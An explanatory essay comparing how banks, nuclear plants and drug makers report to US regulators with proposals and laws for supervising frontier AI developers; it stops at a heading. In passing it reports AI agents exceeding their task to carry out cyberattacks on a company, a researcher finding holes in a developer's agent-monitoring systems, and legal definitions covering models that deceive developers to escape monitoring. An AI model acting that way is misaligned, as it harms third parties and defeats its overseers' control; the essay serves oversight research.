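# Where the model of confidential reporting to bank, nuclear and drug regulators fails for frontier AI developers

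## How banks, nuclear plants and drug makers report to their regulators

Banks, nuclear plant operators and drug makers in the United States must give federal regulators information about themselves that the public sees later or not at all. Regulators can act on this information, sometimes within hours and often without announcing anything. Several authors and at least one AI company have proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

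The proposal is an argument from analogy, and even people who rely on the analogy expect it to fail somewhere. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, borrows from several older forms of oversight but concedes that people built them all for something slower, within one country, and for risks they could describe in advance and mostly undo. According to the paper, bank supervision fails at national borders. Testing that claim requires a closer look at what the older regimes consist of.

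### What supervision is

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills describes supervision as a combination of strong powers for public servants to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can obtain non-public information without a formal investigation by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level, and they can follow up as needed. Their responses can range from informal advice to required changes, delayed product launches and formal enforcement. Either power is weak alone, because officials need non-public information to decide what to do and authority to act on what they find.

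Rules with penalties, by contrast, work by having a legislature or agency write down what it forbids, after which an official proves a breach and a fine follows. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* defines regulation as making the rules, and supervision as monitoring, inspecting and examining banks to see that they follow the rules and also operate in a "safe-and-sound manner". Supervisors have most of their discretion in judging whether a bank is safe and sound, because a bank can obey every specific rule and still be on its way to failure. Tucker, a former central banker, argues in *Supervision in Comparative Perspective* that both regulation and supervision are needed because codes of rules never keep up with a changing industry, so somebody has to do forensic work as well as check compliance.

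Public disclosure resembles confidential reporting to a regulator even less, because the firm gives everyone the same document and no one is required to respond. A one-off audit gives an outsider access to the firm, but only for a fixed scope and period. The auditor then issues an opinion but cannot order the firm to do anything.

Giving officials discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and make them too deferential to the firms they oversee. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's post, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills lists banking, nuclear power and drug safety among the fields where governments already use supervision. Following a single report through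 each shows how much the practice can differ.

### A bank's report

Bank supervision exists to catch a bank's weaknesses before depositors, the government's deposit insurance fund or the wider financial system pay for them.

A state-chartered bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System files a quarterly Call Report, which sets out its balance sheet and income in a fixed format. Most of that report is public. The confidential part begins when examiners, the officials who inspect the bank, ask for the information behind the figures. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, they may review every document the bank holds, including all books and records. Examiners inspect a small community bank periodically and monitor it remotely between examinations. A large bank has a dedicated team that monitors it continuously, looks closely at particular topics and takes part in horizontal reviews, which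 examine one question across several banks.

Since the mid-1990s the Federal Reserve has put more weight on a bank's own systems for finding and controlling risk because, it says, modern banks can shift their positions too quickly for checks on individual transactions to keep pace. Examiners sample few loans if those systems look sound, and more if the bank's internal loan review is poor. They also widen their on-site testing when they believe that managers have been less than candid or have left out something material. A bank that is open with its examiners can therefore expect a lighter examination, which is much of the reason the system relies on conversation as well as forms.

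A bank receives two things back from its supervisors, one of which is a CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 and then assign a composite score on the same scale. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes the ratings as confidential overall judgments that draw on examination results, outstanding findings and what supervisors have learned between examinations. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which sets common standards for US bank examiners, reviewed the academic literature for a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and concluded that CAMELS ratings provide information about a bank's condition that balance-sheet measures and other public material do not readily supply.

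Examiners also give the bank a list of problems to fix. Bank supervisors call the serious ones "matters requiring attention", and the Federal Reserve has a more urgent category, "matters requiring immediate attention". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* prescribes standard language for writing them up, partly so that the bank's board of directors will notice what needs its attention. The public normally sees none of this. If a problem is bad enough, the agencies can issue formal orders and impose fines.

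Both the rating and the list are being rewritten. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision and his deputy told staff to concentrate on material financial risks and stop devoting excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation (Guynn and Williams, 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). For safety and soundness concerns, staff may now issue a matter requiring attention only if they conclude in good faith that a deficiency has significantly harmed the bank's finances or would, if the bank did not correct it, create "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an abnormal probability of abnormal harm, and Guynn and Williams define abnormal as substantially higher than normal or significant.

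The other two federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have put a similar idea into binding form. Their final rule, in the Federal Register (2026), takes effect on 2 November 2026. Their examiners may then issue a matter requiring attention on two grounds:

- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the departure has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.
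- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law.

Lesser concerns can go into a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. In May 2026 the Examination Council proposed a similar change to bank ratings, with comments open until 17 August. The proposal would end the "special consideration" that examiners now give to the management score, and would generally reserve a management score of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk. The agencies had reviewed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found signs that management was the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

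The rule drew 36 comments. Some critics argued that sloppy policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. Others said that the test for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which requires that material harm be likely, would often bring supervisors in too late and stop them from addressing low-probability, high-impact risks. The agencies replied that their experience did not support the claim about early signs, and that a matter requiring attention needs a lower probability of harm than an unsafe practice does. On their reading, an examiner in 2022 could have cited Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, for its exposure to rising interest rates, because a steep rise was reasonably foreseeable. That is a fair answer for interest-rate risk, which banks know how to calculate, but it helps much less with a hazard that nobody can yet quantify.

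Since 2025, American bank regulators have kept their access to banks but chosen to use less of their discretion. Proposals for AI that describe a bank supervisor spotting a worrying pattern and requiring a change are therefore partly out of date.

### A reactor's report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees reactors in order to protect the public from radiation, and its reporting system starts with events.

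Suppose a pump fails at a plant and the reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down automatically. Even if nobody is harmed and no radiation escapes, the operator must telephone the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock. Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations requires the call within four hours for an unplanned automatic shutdown, and within one hour after the operator declares an emergency. The operator must keep the line open if the NRC asks. The regulation lists the events that require a report, so control room staff can check an event against the list instead of judging whether it is worth reporting.

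The NRC also normally posts two or more resident inspectors to a plant, where they work full time. Section 50.70 of the regulations requires the operator to give them rent-free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. It also forbids plant staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. After the shutdown, a resident inspector can walk to the control room, read the logs, question the operators and watch the repair. The inspector knows the plant's equipment and routines, and can compare the telephone account with the state of the machinery.

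The operator must then file a fuller written account, called a licensee event report, within 60 days. It describes what happened, assesses the safety consequences, sets out what the operator will do to prevent a repeat and refers to earlier similar events at the same plant. If inspectors find that the operator fell short, the NRC grades the finding by its importance for safety, on a four-colour scale from green to red, and increases inspection for worse colours. The NRC can also send a special team for a serious event and, as its strongest measure, order a plant to shut down.

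Nuclear reporting relies less than bank reporting on early conversations with the regulator, and far more of it becomes public. The NRC posts most event notifications on its website within days and also publishes the written reports, withholding mainly security-related information. People who cite nuclear power as a precedent for confidential reporting are therefore citing a system in which the public learns of most events soon after the regulator does.

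These details may change. A May 2025 executive order requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within eighteen months, by November 2026.

### A drug trial's report

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees clinical trials to protect participants and, in later phases, to make sure the evidence is good enough to judge the drug.

Reports about drug trials go through more people before they reach the regulator. If a patient taking an experimental drug develops liver failure, the doctor running the trial at that hospital must immediately tell the sponsor, usually the drug company, even if the doctor doesn't blame the drug. The sponsor then has to decide whether the event was serious, whether it was unexpected, and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Under section 312.32 of the FDA's regulations, an event is serious if it kills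 the patient, threatens the patient's life, leads to a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect, or is of comparable medical importance. It is unexpected if it doesn't match what the sponsor has already told the trial's doctors about the drug.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the sponsor must send a safety report to the FDA and to every doctor taking part in its trials of the drug within fifteen calendar days. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven calendar days. It must also identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the significance of the new reaction in light of them.

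The third question, whether the drug caused the harm, is the most delicate because the company that answers it first has a financial stake in the drug. Pushing companies to report everything did not solve this problem. Sponsors had been sending the FDA many single events with little sign of any link to the drug, which made the important reports harder to find, and in 2010 the agency issued a rule with more precise definitions. In April 2024, FDA guidance gave sponsors two years to begin filing many of these reports electronically, in a structured format that its staff can search and compare.

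The FDA's reviewers can compare the report with confidential files from other companies' trials of similar drugs, which no single sponsor can do. If they are worried, they can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. It can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to thirty days later. If the trial is already running, the sponsor must stop recruiting patients, and those already enrolled must stop taking the drug unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue. The trial can resume when the FDA is satisfied.

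Drug makers depend more on their regulator's good opinion than banks or nuclear plants do, because the agency that reads a drug's safety report later decides whether the drug can be sold. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval-based regulation of frontier AI, describes this kind of dependence as a way to get information from developers, who share what they know about safety because they need the regulator's trust to win certification.

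### The seven parts of a reporting regime

Despite their differences, all three regimes have seven features in some form. A reporting system for AI developers would need each of them or a substitute.

1. The firm and the regulator agree on a measure. Bankers and examiners can argue about a capital ratio because both know how to compute one, engineers can estimate how likely an accident is, and trial doctors share a definition of a serious reaction. Judgment enters everywhere, CAMELS included, but it works on quantities and categories that both sides accept. Guynn and Williams lean on this when they offer a clear case of significant harm: a loss that would leave the bank "less than well capitalized".

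2. The firm knows its own condition. Federal Reserve examiners must now generally accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that the bank has fixed a problem, unless those auditors are ineffective, absent or have not checked. A bank that finds a serious deficiency by itself and promptly starts to repair it will presumptively get a non-binding observation in place of a formal finding. Both policies presuppose a firm that can see inside itself.

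3. Reports arrive on a timetable that suits the hazard. A reactor operator has hours and a trial sponsor has days. Banks get a full examination every twelve months as a rule, or every eighteen if they are healthy and small enough. In September 2026 the agencies doubled the size limit for the longer cycle to $6 billion in assets, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

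4. Somebody competent reads the report. Bank examiners, resident inspectors and the FDA's medical reviewers have enough training to doubt what they read, and they or their agencies see more than one firm. That wider view takes effort to keep up: Guynn and Williams have told the teams for the largest banks to stop horizontal reviews unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular one outweigh its costs.

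5. A rule settles who else may know. Banking has the strictest. US law treats examination reports and the like as confidential supervisory information, which a bank may not disclose without permission, and Federal Reserve staff hold that even the fact of an examination falls under it. The FDA generally will not confirm that an unannounced trial exists, although in July 2025 it published more than 200 of its past letters declining to approve drugs. The NRC, as its event notices show, keeps much less back.

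6. The regulator can do something about what it reads. Behind the private letter to a bank stand cease-and-desist orders, daily fines and the loss of deposit insurance. The NRC can suspend a licence and the FDA can stop a trial or refuse a drug. Regulators rarely go that far, but firms answer the early, informal questions knowing that they could.

7. The firm has a settled relation to the state. Tucker traces bank supervision to a bargain. Private banks promise money on demand, which makes them fragile, and the central bank stands ready to lend when depositors take fright, so it needs to know whether its borrowers are sound. He admits that the story fits Britain better than the United States, which for much of the nineteenth century passed banking statutes with nothing recognisable as a central bank behind them, and whose agencies still show a "deep disregard for each other". Even so, he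 thinks that the purpose pulls officials back after every crisis, wherever they happen to sit. A bank that opens its books knows what the government wants from them: to learn whether the bank is sound and, if it is not, whether anyone can rescue it or wind it up without sending the taxpayer the bill.

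## The case for supervising AI developers and what they must report today

Frontier AI developers have no such bargain with the state. Wills thinks legislatures should impose one, beginning with a prohibition. For example, no company could train a model using more than a set amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. A supervised developer would file regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and officials would follow up as bank supervisors do. At first they would mostly learn, and pass good safety practices from one developer to the next. If they later found a serious risk, they could intervene, and in an extreme case revoke a licence.

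### Wills's argument

Wills accepts supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, so he has to rule out the alternatives. He thinks rigid rules would soon be out of date because AI changes so quickly. Lawsuits are a poor fit for harms to a whole society, such as those from a weapon developed with a model's help. Voluntary commitments let the company that built a risky model decide whether to release it. Strict limits now would hold back a useful technology, and Wills concedes that many of the gravest dangers are still speculative. Supervision lets a government ask little of developers at first, build up expertise, and tighten its oversight quickly if evidence of danger grows.

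*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* says good AI policy has a "Goldilocks ambition" to keep the benefits of innovation while avoiding the risks. Much of the argument depends on this high aim, because hardly any fixed rule could do both. A government willing to accept more delay or more risk might get by with compulsory disclosure and strict liability, in which case supervision would fail Wills's own test.

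The test also requires that supervision could succeed. Here Wills relies on the older regimes, in which governments supervise firms that know more than the regulators do. Those regimes are good precedents for officials who have to learn from the companies they oversee, but weaker ones when the company is also unsure what its product can do.

### Five conditions for close supervision

Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the most intensive version of Wills's idea, which he calls "dedicated continuous supervision". A team of officials watches one company all the time and gets to know it well. He finds this in full only in finance and nuclear power, and explains why with five conditions. Three make close supervision desirable: firms can game fixed rules, they are hard to understand, and their safety can deteriorate quickly. The other two make it affordable: accidents are very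 damaging, and there are few firms to watch.

The evidence that AI developers game rules is the thinnest. Banks have a history of obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which is harder to do when officials can ask for anything than when they rely on a form. Bennett admits that he doesn't know which features of an industry make gaming likely, or whether AI has them. AI developers do have the opportunity. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that current laws largely let them decide which changes to a model are big enough to disclose, but it doesn't document a developer exploiting this.

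The evidence on complexity is better. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Since one outsider could do this in three weeks while working on only some of the systems, a regulator shouldn't assume that the people who built them understand them fully.

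AI also meets the condition on speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has a stake in the subject, but few would dispute this. Bennett's condition concerns how fast safety can get worse, which isn't quite the same as how fast models improve. Kwon and Casper connect the two by pointing out that staff inside a company can retrain a model, give it new tools and connect it to other models in small steps, with no release date to prompt a new check.

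Bennett assumes the stakes are high. Serious incidents have already happened, but a catastrophe comparable to a banking crisis is still a forecast. In 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that within six to twelve months more capable agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Albert Ziegler, who heads AI at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, is less alarmed. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story, he says his team has not seen the disastrous mix of concealment and unprecedented ability that people fear.

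The last condition is easy to check because it depends on the number of firms. Bennett counts between three and six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear plants and the eight bank holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervises most fully. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of those eight. At that rate, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 officials, the staff of a small agency. The number of firms could grow because reproducing a given capability gets cheaper over time, and Bennett expects that a larger group would need tiers of supervision.

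On this evidence, AI meets three of the five conditions (complexity, speed and few firms) and probably meets a fourth, on stakes. It is unclear whether it meets the fifth, on gaming. Bennett cautions that finance and nuclear power may have close supervision partly because their disasters frightened the public, in which case the five conditions would explain less than they seem to.

### Who else points to the banks

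In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that the team could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks Amodei has left out the important part, the power to make companies act. According to 凤凰网, she pointed out that examiners at a large bank can order it to drop a line of business, limit its growth, force out its managers and in extreme cases close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate and publish but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. If the company also chose them, controlled what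 they saw and could ignore their findings, she said, they would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic can already set up.

That criticism is fair when applied to the voluntary arrangement that Amodei offered to begin at once. He also wants legislation, and defends voluntary standards as a step companies can take in parallel because passing laws takes time. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, starts from the same essay but goes straight to government supervision. His opinion article, published in Arabic as *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, asks Congress to create an AI supervision office whose examiners would work with each developer from the earliest stages of designing a model.

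Hughes also borrows the annual stress test, in which the largest American banks must show they could survive a severe recession under scenarios set by the Federal Reserve. An AI developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of something such as a power grid or a payment network, in a scenario the company had not seen beforehand. This is one of the more concrete proposals in the debate, and it usefully tests the staff as well as the model.

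Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, had already made the fullest case for bank supervision as the model in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article in May. They argue that the leading AI developers resemble banks, which are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for a single approval. Banks also tell supervisors things they could never safely tell the public. The professors suggest a new supervisor, paid for by fees on the industry. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics.

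Others who look to finance for a model favour a self-regulatory body. Thomas (2026) proposed in April that the US government oversee one for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar industry-funded standards body and said he wanted it working before the end of the year. Such a body might be quicker to staff than a public agency, but the industry would pay for and partly run its own overseer. Fewer people support the strict bank model, in which public officials have powers of their own, than the frequent mention of finance suggests.

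### The case against another body of experts

*Experts Everywhere*, a blog post written in reply to Conti-Brown and Werbach, rejects the idea of supervising AI developers altogether. Its first objection is that examiners don't prevent failures. According to the post, Silvergate, Signature and First Republic collapsed in 2023 because they borrowed short-term and lent long-term, an elementary mistake that their supervisors missed. The second is that AI software matters too much to national security for developers to share it with a government that has a poor record of keeping secrets. The third is that experts should advise the people who decide rather than decide themselves.

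The first objection has credible support. Tarullo (2026) recalls that the bank failures of March 2023 alarmed the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC enough to take extraordinary measures over a single weekend, and that Congress soon held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision". Hill and Hughes both concede that bank supervisors have sometimes failed to act and have grown too close to banks. Still, a list of failed banks is a poor basis for judging supervisors, because the public rarely hears about a bank that changed course after a private warning.

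Bennett replies that a company able to mislead a resident team of examiners could mislead any other regulator more easily. But he thinks close supervision worsens regulatory capture, the tendency of officials to side with the firms they oversee. A common remedy is to rotate examiners between firms. Hughes would move the chief examiner at each AI developer after three years, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency allows five years at a bank.

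Wills shares the worry about secrets, because officials with access to a developer's information become targets for hackers and spies. Bennett would limit the danger by having officials examine a model's inner workings on the developer's premises, without taking a copy away.

The third objection is more about democracy than AI. The blogger cites *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. That ruling concerns who interprets a statute, so it would not stop Congress from explicitly giving examiners discretion, as a supervision law would have to do. A reader who dislikes unelected officials having that much discretion has a real disagreement with Wills that changes to the law's design won't settle.

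### What developers must file now

Developers must file reports, some of them confidential, but no law yet gives officials in California, New York or Brussels the standing access that a bank examiner has. Kwon and Casper analysed the main laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Regime | Whom it covers | What developers file | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
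| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | A registration statement; quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A safety and security framework; a report on each model placed on the market; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
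| The White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that signed it | Nothing that the law requires | No official by law |

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU starts with the model and presumes that it poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

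*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This matters for models used internally, because a duty on the developer can apply before it releases anything. California and New York partly follow this approach. Their laws single out large companies but tie several duties to particular models.

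Much of what these developers must produce is public. In California and New York they must post a safety framework on their websites, review it every year, and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model. The exception is the quarterly summary, which goes to the state in confidence and is the closest thing in American AI law to a bank's private dealings with its examiners.

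New York will send its summaries to a department whose staff already supervise banks and insurers. Large developers must file a registration statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. Registration begins in November 2026. California has no register, so officials there must work out which companies the law covers.

Incident reports are narrower than they sound. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

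- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute reserves the term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
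- A model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A reactor operator must telephone the NRC about an automatic shutdown that hurt nobody. Under California's law, only the last kind of incident is reportable if it has caused no harm. The EU's Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the developer never released the model involved.

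The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, has no legal force. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC adds that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or to whom they will report. The accord is therefore not yet a definite source of information for the government.

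### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their models internally long before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern.

Kwon and Casper give reasons to worry more about internal deployment than about released products. Companies often remove safeguards for internal research and use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let a model write code, launch training runs and direct other models. Customers and outside researchers, who would notice odd behaviour in a released product, see none of this. Developers also use these models to build the next generation, so a problem in an internal model can carry over into later products.

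Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed if only the developer can use it. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out a publicly sold model that the developer also uses to work on its own training code. They instead count any model whose work materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Their definition suits a regulator better because the danger comes from what the model can access, and releasing the model publicly doesn't remove that danger.

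California and New York address internal use directly and in nearly identical words. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". When it reports an incident, it must note any connection with internal use. The quarterly summaries also cover internal use.

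Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the hours it runs or how far the company depends on it. The quarterly summaries don't depend on the definition, which limits the effect of the omission. But they cover only assessments the developer has made, and a developer that considers its use modest may have made fewer.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to internal deployment, and gives arguments on both sides. The argument for coverage is that the Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use". The argument against is that Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that comes before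 a system or model reaches the market or goes into service.

Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal use. They read the research exemption as protecting work such as studying how a model behaves, and doubt that a company could claim it when using AI to speed up commercial product development. In their view, Article 2(8) applies to what happens before any deployment, internal or external, so it doesn't exempt the deployment itself.

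The most capable models raise a further difficulty, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places one "on the market". But Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models that a developer uses in its own operations, since using a model usually means connecting it to tools and infrastructure.

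However, the same recital exempts a model from these duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. A developer could argue that its automated researcher qualifies, though a regulator could answer that the research is how the company makes its product. Much of this work also happens in California, so whether the Act applies may depend on whether a system's output is used in the EU.

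These doubts affect what the AI Office receives. For a model on the market, the Code requires a detailed report, including an account of how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. For a model used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly the developer's safety framework, which the Code defines as a high-level description, and reports of any serious incidents. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the developer should have to submit the detailed report too.

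The American summaries are thin in another way. Both states ask for summaries of risk assessments and leave out the test results and logs behind them. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal deployments. To fill the gap, they propose questions under four headings: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who governs their use. Some of them are questions that an examiner could put to any developer tomorrow:

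- What share of the company's internal computing for running AI models goes to internally deployed ones?
- Do the models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the code that trains frontier models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing the answers only in broad terms and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They acknowledge that a regulator might dislike what it learns, but argue that developers still gain by finding a dangerous practice before it causes an incident. This argument may not persuade a company racing its rivals, so answering the questions would probably have to be compulsory.

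Officials can ask about a model only if they know it exists. The NRC has inspectors at the plant, and the FDA sees a trial's protocol before the first patient takes the drug. By contrast, Kwon and Casper find that most duties in AI law begin at release. Officials will learn from New York's register which companies are building frontier models, but not which models those companies run internally or how capable they are. An official with the power to demand documents may therefore not know which documents exist. California gives some protection to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report their concerns, so officials may first hear about an unreleased model from one of these employees.

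## No agreed measure of AI safety

An official who obtains an unreleased model's test results still has to decide whether they call for action. Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and drug reviewers make this kind of decision with the help of numerical thresholds set in advance, with consequences attached.

### How a number triggers action

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors lost anything. Supervisors divide it by the bank's assets, weighted for risk, to get a capital ratio. Suppose a bank with $9 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets loses $1.5 billion on bad loans. Its ratio falls from 9% to below 8%, which makes it undercapitalised under US law. Section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act then requires the bank to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and restricts its growth and dividends. If its tangible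 equity falls to 2% of its total assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship. These triggers, which Congress added in 1991 after supervisors had let insolvent savings institutions stay open for years, bind officials as well as banks.

Bank regulators have some discretion over what counts as capital. Under the Federal Reserve's current capital rule, *12 CFR Part 217*, the Board can exclude an item whose terms make it less able to absorb losses. A banker who objects at least knows which line of the calculation is in dispute.

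Banks that trade heavily also have to estimate their value-at-risk, a daily loss that their trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or two or three days out of 250. Once a quarter, each bank must count the days on which its losses exceeded the estimate over the previous 250 business days, according to *Regulatory Capital*, a set of answers from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The main part of the bank's capital requirement for trading is the sum of its value-at-risk and a second estimate based on the most stressed market period, multiplied by a factor that depends on this count (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*). The factor is 3 for up to four such days, 3.4 for five, and rises to 4 for ten or more. If the two estimates add up to $200 million, a fifth such day raises this part of the requirement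 from $600 million to $680 million.

The NRC's number is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages a reactor's core. When inspectors find that an operator's poor performance has degraded the plant, the NRC estimates how much the chance has gone up. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since 18 May, gives the bands:

| Colour of finding | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
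|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a bad maintenance procedure has disabled a pump, and running a full year without the pump would add 60 in a million to the chance of core damage. If the pump was out of action for one month, the increase averaged over the year is 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If the operator took four months to notice, the increase is 20 in a million and the finding is yellow, which brings more inspection. A panel reviews any finding that looks worse than green. The operator can dispute the estimate at a public conference and later appeal, and the NRC aims to finish within 255 days.

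For drugs, the familiar number is how many trials are needed to show that the product works. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and the FDA's default was two well-controlled trials. In February 2026, two senior officials announced that one trial would normally be enough if supported by confirmatory evidence, which can include trials of related drugs or data on how the disease runs without treatment. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA leaders complained about how the agency had developed and announced the change. In June, the FDA published draft guidance on it.

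The usual threshold for a drug trial is a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which means that a useless drug would pass no more than once in 40 trials, and would pass two trials in a row no more than once in 1,600 attempts. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA now says that the right threshold depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. If ten of every hundred candidate drugs work and trials detect nine of them, about two useless drugs will also pass. If only one in a hundred works, about two useless drugs will still pass, so most of the drugs that pass will be useless. The FDA may therefore ask for a stricter result when a drug seems unlikely to work, and accept a weaker one when other evidence is strong.

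The FDA decides whether a drug is safe by weighing its harms against its benefits, without a single cut-off. Drug regulation therefore relies least on numbers when judging safety, the question that matters most for AI.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The thresholds in AI law are based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Developers that cross them in California or New York have to file reports but do not have to stop. Officials would have to rely on tests such as METR's to find out what a model can do.

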